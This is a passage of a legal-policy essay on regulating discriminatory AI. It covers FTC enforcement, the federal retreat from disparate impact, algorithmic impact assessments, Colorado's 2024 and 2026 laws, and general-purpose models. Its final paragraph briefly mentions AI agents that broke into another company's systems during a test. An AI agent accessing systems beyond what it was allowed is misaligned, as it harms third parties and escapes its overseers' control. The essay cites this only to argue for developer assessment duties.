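Congress never gave the FTC a detailed code for data security. Over about two decades, the agency developed standards by publishing guidance and suing companies whose protections it considered unreasonable. Nearly all of those companies settled, and the FTC published the settlements, known as consent decrees. Other companies read the guidance to learn what to do and the settlements to learn what to avoid. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog have compared the result to common law, the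 law that judges develop case by case.

Selbst and Barocas would have the FTC treat discriminatory AI the same way. An early case might involve a vendor that never compared its tool's results for men and women, and a later one a vendor that made the comparison but ignored what it found. Each settlement would bind only one company, but the rest of the industry would learn what the FTC considered reasonable. The approach combines ex post liability with some of the benefit of ex ante regulation. Selbst and Barocas also discuss formal rules, which the FTC had begun to explore in August 2022, but they think the FTC could more easily repeat its data security approach.

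The proposal also fits Selbst's account of negligence. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), one of the data security cases, a federal appeals court traced the FTC's standard to the common law of negligence. An agency that investigated many vendors would also see a series of similar failures, which Selbst thought ordinary courts would not see.

But the court in *LabMD* refused to enforce the FTC's order because it required the company to make its security reasonable without specifying what to do or stop doing. An order to make a hiring tool "reasonably fair" could fail for the same reason.

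### Two legal objections

Opponents could argue that unfairness does not include discrimination, which Congress dealt with in separate civil rights laws. Two FTC commissioners dissented when the agency accused a group of car dealerships of unfairly charging customers more because of their race. Selbst and Barocas expect business groups to build on that dissent, according to The Regulatory Review. They answer that Congress gave the FTC a general power over unfair commerce so that it could fill gaps in other laws, and that nothing in the three-part test excludes an injury because it is discriminatory.

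The other objection comes from the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. Data security is a helpful precedent for the FTC because the agency used the same general statutory language to regulate that large new field and faced similar challenges to its authority.

Both objections are serious. In September 2023 a federal court in Texas relied on the major questions doctrine to rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not treat discrimination as an unfair practice under a statute whose test for unfairness is very similar to the FTC's. The ruling does not bind the FTC, but a court might use the same reasoning to reject the proposal.

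### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2023, Selbst and Barocas described an FTC that was more willing to take on companies than it had been for forty years. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) recount how President Trump has since turned federal policy against disparate impact. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", reconsider pending cases and consent decrees that relied on it, and explore whether federal law could override state protections.

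In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact provisions in its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. Only agencies could enforce those provisions, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision barred private citizens from bringing disparate impact claims under Title VI. The repeal did not change the law for private hiring.

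In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued two opinions that bear more directly on Selbst's cases. The office concluded in one that the EEOC's guidance on disparate impact under Title VII is unconstitutional, and in the other that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. Under the second opinion, the refused borrower would lose her most likely discrimination claim under that Act.

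These changes expose a weakness in the FTC proposal. The FTC could start acting against discriminatory AI without a new statute, but it can also stop without one. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, so no one else can bring the claim if the agency declines to. The data security approach is especially vulnerable because it depends on the agency bringing cases steadily. An FTC that followed the April 2025 order would bring no new cases on a disparate impact theory, and it might reopen old settlements that relied on one.

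Title VII claims are more durable. An executive order cannot repeal the 1991 statute, and Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can withdraw the legal opinions. *When Machines Discriminate*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, makes the same point as part of a campaign for state and private enforcement. Despite the weaknesses that Barocas and Selbst found in it, the applicant's lawsuit now looks more dependable than help from a federal agency.

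Banks and colleagues are more worried about the Supreme Court, because its decisions will outlast any president. The Court increasingly interprets the Constitution to forbid decisions that take account of race, even when the aim is to reduce inequality. A company that chooses a model because it treats racial groups more equally is taking account of race. If the Court prohibited that, fixing a racially biased model could become legally risky.

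### Are algorithms easier to challenge than people?

Kim and Eisler think scholars have been too pessimistic about disparate impact and AI. An investigator can rerun a model's decision with one detail of the résumé changed. Nobody can do this with a manager, who may judge the same résumé differently in the morning and in the afternoon. The investigator can also compare a model's results for different groups without understanding how the model works. For example, researchers had commercial language models evaluate about 361,000 résumés and measured consistent differences by race and sex.

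An algorithm also makes it easier to identify the practice that caused the harm. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women, partly because thousands of managers had decided pay and promotions in their own ways. The court in *Mobley*, by contrast, could treat Workday's system as one "unified policy".

This is a good answer to doubts about the first step, but it is less convincing for the second. Kim and Eisler argue that a company will struggle to justify a model it cannot explain, but Barocas and Selbst argued that a statistical correlation may be enough without an explanation. In the example above, anyone with the model could measure the gap between men and women exactly, but the company could still show that its predictions matched the ratings.

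The new argument is stronger at the third step. Kim and Eisler cite research by Emily Black, Barocas and others showing that many models can often perform a task about equally well. An expert could try several, compare their effects on each group, and show the court a fairer one. That would give the court a specific alternative instead of a vague suggestion that the employer should fix its model. But an expert who measured accuracy against biased ratings would still undervalue the fairest model.

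Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful lawsuits mainly on missing information. Applicants often do not know that software screened them, and they see only their own results. The cases that do surface can be unusually clear-cut. For example, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup because its software automatically rejected applicants based on their age, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

To find less obvious cases, Kim and Eisler want courts to let testers sue after sending fictitious applications through hiring systems, as courts already allow in housing. They would also require employers to report outcomes by group and give regulators a right to see aggregate results. These measures could reveal that the model recommends 50 men for every 30 women. To trace that gap to the supervisors' ratings, someone would also need to know how the company chose its training data and whether it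 had checked the data for bias.

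## Impact assessments and records required before harm

A law could require the vendor to study its hiring tool before selling it and to record its findings and decisions, which would show the rejected applicant's lawyer where to look for evidence. Selbst examined this kind of law, which requires an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), in his 2021 article. An AIA requirement applies before harm occurs (ex ante) and governs the firm's process rather than the result, so a firm could complete an assessment properly and still release a bad system.

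### The model from environmental law

Impact assessments come from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires US federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead. Congress had government projects in mind, but courts applied the act to any project that needs federal money or a federal permit, so private companies have been doing impact assessments for as long as governments have. Lawmakers have since borrowed the method for privacy, sentencing and police technology. Canada adopted a version for algorithms, although Selbst wrote in an August 2021 draft of *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that there was some doubt about how often officials completed it when required.

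Selbst thinks impact assessments are most useful when a project's effects on society are unknown and hard to measure, when the people building it could estimate those effects but have too little reason to, and when the public has no other way to learn about them. He argues that algorithms meet all these conditions. The hiring vendor could easily compare its tool's results for men and women but gains little by doing so, and an applicant who sees only her own rejection cannot make that comparison.

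Selbst treated AIAs as an "achievable second-best approach" and accepted that some technologies, such as facial recognition, might need stronger rules immediately. He also took seriously the worry that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law and would waste it on a stopgap. But he argued that lawmakers who skipped AIAs would be working "partly in the dark", which would lead to unintended consequences and probably more resistance from industry.

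### What happens to one test result

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is meant to make builders think about harm early, while the design is still easy to change. It is also meant to create a record of their decisions and reasons, which courts and regulators can use to hold them to account and lawmakers can use to write better rules.

Suppose the hiring vendor tests its tool before launch and finds that it recommends women at 60 percent of the rate for men. An engineer suspects that the supervisors' ratings are biased and says that checking them would take two months. A manager decides to launch anyway because a competitor is about to. The assessment contains the test result, the engineer's suggestion and the manager's reason.

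Having to write that reason down might make the manager change her mind, in which case the early thinking has worked. If she doesn't, a regulator can still use the file. The regulator could compare files from fifty vendors to see whether those that checked their ratings ended up with smaller gaps and, if so, require the check.

If the applicant sues, her lawyer can also ask for the file, which describes the less discriminatory alternative that she would otherwise struggle to identify. In a negligence case over a medical tool, a similar file could show that the developer knew about a weakness and what it would have cost to fix.

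### Why firms may write less

The manager can foresee that lawsuit too. She could protect the company by not running the test, discussing the result only in conversation, or describing the gap so vaguely that nobody could use it.

An algorithmic impact assessment relies on the firm's own knowledge, so any law requiring one has to leave the firm some discretion over how to do it. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst argues that firms will use that discretion to undermine the requirements because they want to make a profit and avoid liability. He concludes that early assessment will improve designs only in organizations that feel a social obligation, and that others will treat it as paperwork.

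Selbst is more hopeful about the records, because he thinks they can be useful without full compliance. This is plausible if the aim is to improve policy. If thirty of a hundred files are candid, a regulator can learn a good deal from them, and can at least see from the other seventy which questions firms avoid. It is less convincing for the applicant, who needs the file on one particular tool. If that file isn't candid, the others may not help her.

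Selbst also expects firms to become more willing over time, as AIAs contribute to a wider culture of accountability among engineers. To help this along, he wants regulators to learn how the industry works. They could ask for documents at "pause points", the stages of development when a firm can readily hand information over, and build on documentation standards that engineers are already developing. This would make honest records easier to produce, but it would not remove the manager's worry that they could be used against the firm in court.

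In the August 2021 draft, Selbst also doubted that independent assessors would solve the problem, because they would depend on the industry for income and would need a reputation for being friendly to it. He already saw signs of this among firms that audit algorithms, and some companies were using audits for publicity.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Even an honest assessor has to choose what to measure. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, a paper from the same year, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a measurable stand-in for harm that the people involved have agreed to use, not something assessors simply find. It can differ greatly from the harm people suffer. An environmental assessment, for example, estimates how much a project will pollute a river, but the harm is illness among people who drink the water.

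The invented hiring example from the previous section, in which the supervisors' ratings overlooked 20 capable women, has the same problem.

| What the assessor measures, per 100 applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions of supervisors' ratings | 0 | 0 |
| Applicants recommended | 50 | 30 |
| Capable applicants overlooked | 0 | 20 |

A vendor that reported only the top row could truthfully say its tool was equally accurate for both sexes. The bottom row comes closest to measuring the harm, but the vendor cannot fill it in without a fairer measure of performance than the ratings.

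This objection also weakens the case for partial compliance. If the whole industry settled on the measure in the top row, a regulator could read a hundred candid files without learning about the 20 women. The open-ended questions that Selbst prefers to a fixed form would help, because an assessor who had to describe how the tool might harm women would have more reason to think about the ratings. Metcalf and colleagues would also involve the people a system affects and experts from several fields.

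They add that an assessment creates accountability only if somebody can demand changes because of it. Companies that assess their own effect on human rights often decide for themselves what to do about the findings, with only public criticism to restrain them.

### Colorado's 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which would have tested these ideas. It covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have required both the developers who build such systems and the deployers who use them to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination".

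This law would have required the vendor to give employers documentation of how it had evaluated the hiring tool before offering it, along with any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The employer would have had to complete its own impact assessment, covering that risk and what it had done about it, repeat the assessment at least once a year, and keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the tool. The attorney general could have demanded the vendor's documentation and the employer's assessment, which would have given someone outside the company the power to act on the findings, as Metcalf and colleagues recommend.

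The public would have learned much less, because the state's open records law would not have applied to the files the attorney general collected, and companies had to publish only summaries on their websites. The applicant could not have sued under the act, but she could still have brought an ordinary discrimination claim, and her lawyer could have asked for the records in that case.

Several provisions would have made it safer for a firm to keep honest records. Testing a system for discrimination would not itself have counted as discrimination. A firm that met the act's requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption. A firm that found and fixed a violation through its own testing would have had a defense if it also followed a recognized standard for managing AI risk.

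But the presumption and the defense applied only when the attorney general sued. In an ordinary discrimination case, the applicant could have used the test result against a vendor that had fully complied with the act, so a cautious company lawyer might still have advised the vendor to document less.

The law also fit parts of Selbst's proposal poorly. It did not expressly require an employer to finish its first assessment before using a tool, although one of the two purposes of an AIA is to make firms think about impacts early. It dealt only with discrimination, so it would not have covered a diagnostic tool that missed tumors equally often in all groups of patients, and it exempted systems that the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared. Of Selbst's three cases, it covered hiring best.

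### What replaced it

No company ever had to comply with the law. The state moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the law. It argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to the news site CFO Dive. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the attorney general confirmed after a federal lawsuit that he would not enforce the law that summer.

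By then the Colorado General Assembly had passed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the Senate approved 34 to 1 and Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. CBS News (2026) reported that Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time.

| | 2024 law, repealed before it took effect | 2026 law, due to start January 1, 2027 |
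|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | At least once a year, by the deployer | Not required |
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | On developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risks the developer must disclose to deployers | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Records | Assessments and related records | Records needed to show compliance, such as version numbers and change logs |
| Existing discrimination claims | Unchanged | Preserved, with fault divided between developer and deployer |

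For Selbst's purposes, changing which risks a developer must disclose may matter almost as much as dropping the assessments. The 2026 law does not require a vendor to compare its results for men and women, and a vendor that never does so has no known gap to report. The remaining records could help the applicant find out which version of the tool assessed her, but probably not whether anyone checked the ratings.

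The new law helps the applicant in one respect if she sues, by confirming that she can hold the vendor liable as well as the employer under Colorado's discrimination law if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended. Neither company can use their contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, and complying with the new law is not a defense. Colorado has therefore moved from ex ante regulation toward ex post liability, which gives the applicant a clearer claim against the vendor but reduces the vendor's duty to create the evidence she would need.

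Enforcement may be light. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need two-fifths of one extra employee. In October 2026 the department published draft rules and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise would not bind the department, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected in late November that the law would start on January 1.

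Colorado's lawmakers dropped the algorithmic impact assessments but kept the notices, the discrimination claims and a reduced set of records. This suggests that Selbst was too optimistic in treating the assessments as the achievable option. Colorado's experience doesn't show whether firms would have written honest assessments, because none had to write one.

### Models with no single task

Both Colorado laws focus on particular kinds of decisions, an approach that is easier to apply when a company builds a tool to make one of those decisions. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst, Barocas and Suresh Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that pre-release assessments are much less effective for general-purpose AI than for task-specific AI.

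The hiring model in the earlier example only predicts ratings. A tester can set aside the records of some past employees, have the model predict their ratings and count the mistakes. The tester knows what to measure and what kind of data the model will receive, and another tester with the same data should get the same result.

A general-purpose language model learns by predicting missing words in enormous amounts of text. It isn't designed for a particular job, so testers have no obvious task to test it on. They use sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, but these questions are often very different from the work people give the model. The questions also can't cover every use, since one customer may ask the model to rank job applicants and another to write children's stories.

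The results may also be hard to reproduce, because customers adapt the model with their own instructions and extra training. Two employers could use the same model to rank the same applicants and get different gaps between men's and women's rankings. An applicant could not learn from the developer's pre-release assessment which gap affected her.

Responsibility is harder to trace as well. One company may train the model, another may adapt it for recruitment, and a third may build it into a product that the employer buys. The first company knows the most about the original training data but may not know that anyone uses the model for hiring. The employer knows how it uses the product but knows little about the model's training. A complete record of what went wrong could be spread across all three companies and the employer.

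Under products liability law, a supplier of parts is generally liable only if the part itself was defective or the supplier was substantially involved in building it into the product. This rule assumes a court can still tell the part from the product. Wang and colleagues point out that further training changes the model itself, so a court would have to work out who changed what and which change caused the harm. They expect this to make lawsuits longer and more expensive. They do not want to excuse the original developers, which are few and powerful and keep control over the systems they release.

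Under the 2026 Colorado law, an employer that repurposes a general chatbot to rank applicants may get no documentation from the chatbot's developer. A developer owes an employer documentation only if it offered the tool for decisions of this kind, for example by marketing or licensing it for them.

### Regulating the use or the model

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations, the main one being that regulators should generally focus on what people use AI for and what happens as a result, rather than on how the technology works. A rule about hiring would then apply equally to a specialized tool and a chatbot, and would be harder to evade. When the European Union regulated crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers instead altered plants' genes with chemicals and radiation, which may have been no safer.

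On this approach, an impact assessment could still work at the point of use. An employer that wants a chatbot to rank salespeople has given it a task, so it can test the chatbot on that task. The employer would still need the model's developer to explain the model's known weaknesses.

Their second recommendation is to use technical triggers, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, only as a last resort. They would allow such triggers when rules about uses are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its drawbacks. A computing threshold can exclude a small model that spreads misinformation and cover a large one that only simulates the climate.

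The third approach is to study all the steps that lead to a harm and protect whatever already blocks it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials, equipment and time. If AI supplies the knowledge, controls on materials may still work, but keeping dangerous methods out of published papers may not. Regulators should therefore find out which obstacles current law depends on and whether AI is removing them.

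The case for regulating the most capable models directly is also strong, and Wang and colleagues set out much of it themselves. Regulators can verify how much computing power a developer used, so everyone knows whom the rule covers. They can also act before the developer releases the model, which matters most for harms that no later lawsuit could put right, such as an engineered pandemic. Governments regulate nuclear plants in detail for the same reason.

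Wang and colleagues criticize S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable critical harm. They argue that such an assessment ignores how people will use the model. This objection is good when the harm is discrimination in hiring, but weaker when the question is whether a model can break into a computer network, because a tester then has a clear target and the ability is worrying whoever the customers are.

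AI can also cause harm before it has any customers. In the earlier example of AI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test, no employer or hospital was using the agents, so a rule about hiring or medicine would not have applied. A duty on the developer to assess the test beforehand and record its precautions would have applied. Wang and colleagues would probably treat such a duty as a last resort, but it could meet their conditions if the danger was serious enough. It would also make the conflict between records and liability acute, because the developer would be writing the main evidence for a lawsuit in which it was the obvious defendant.
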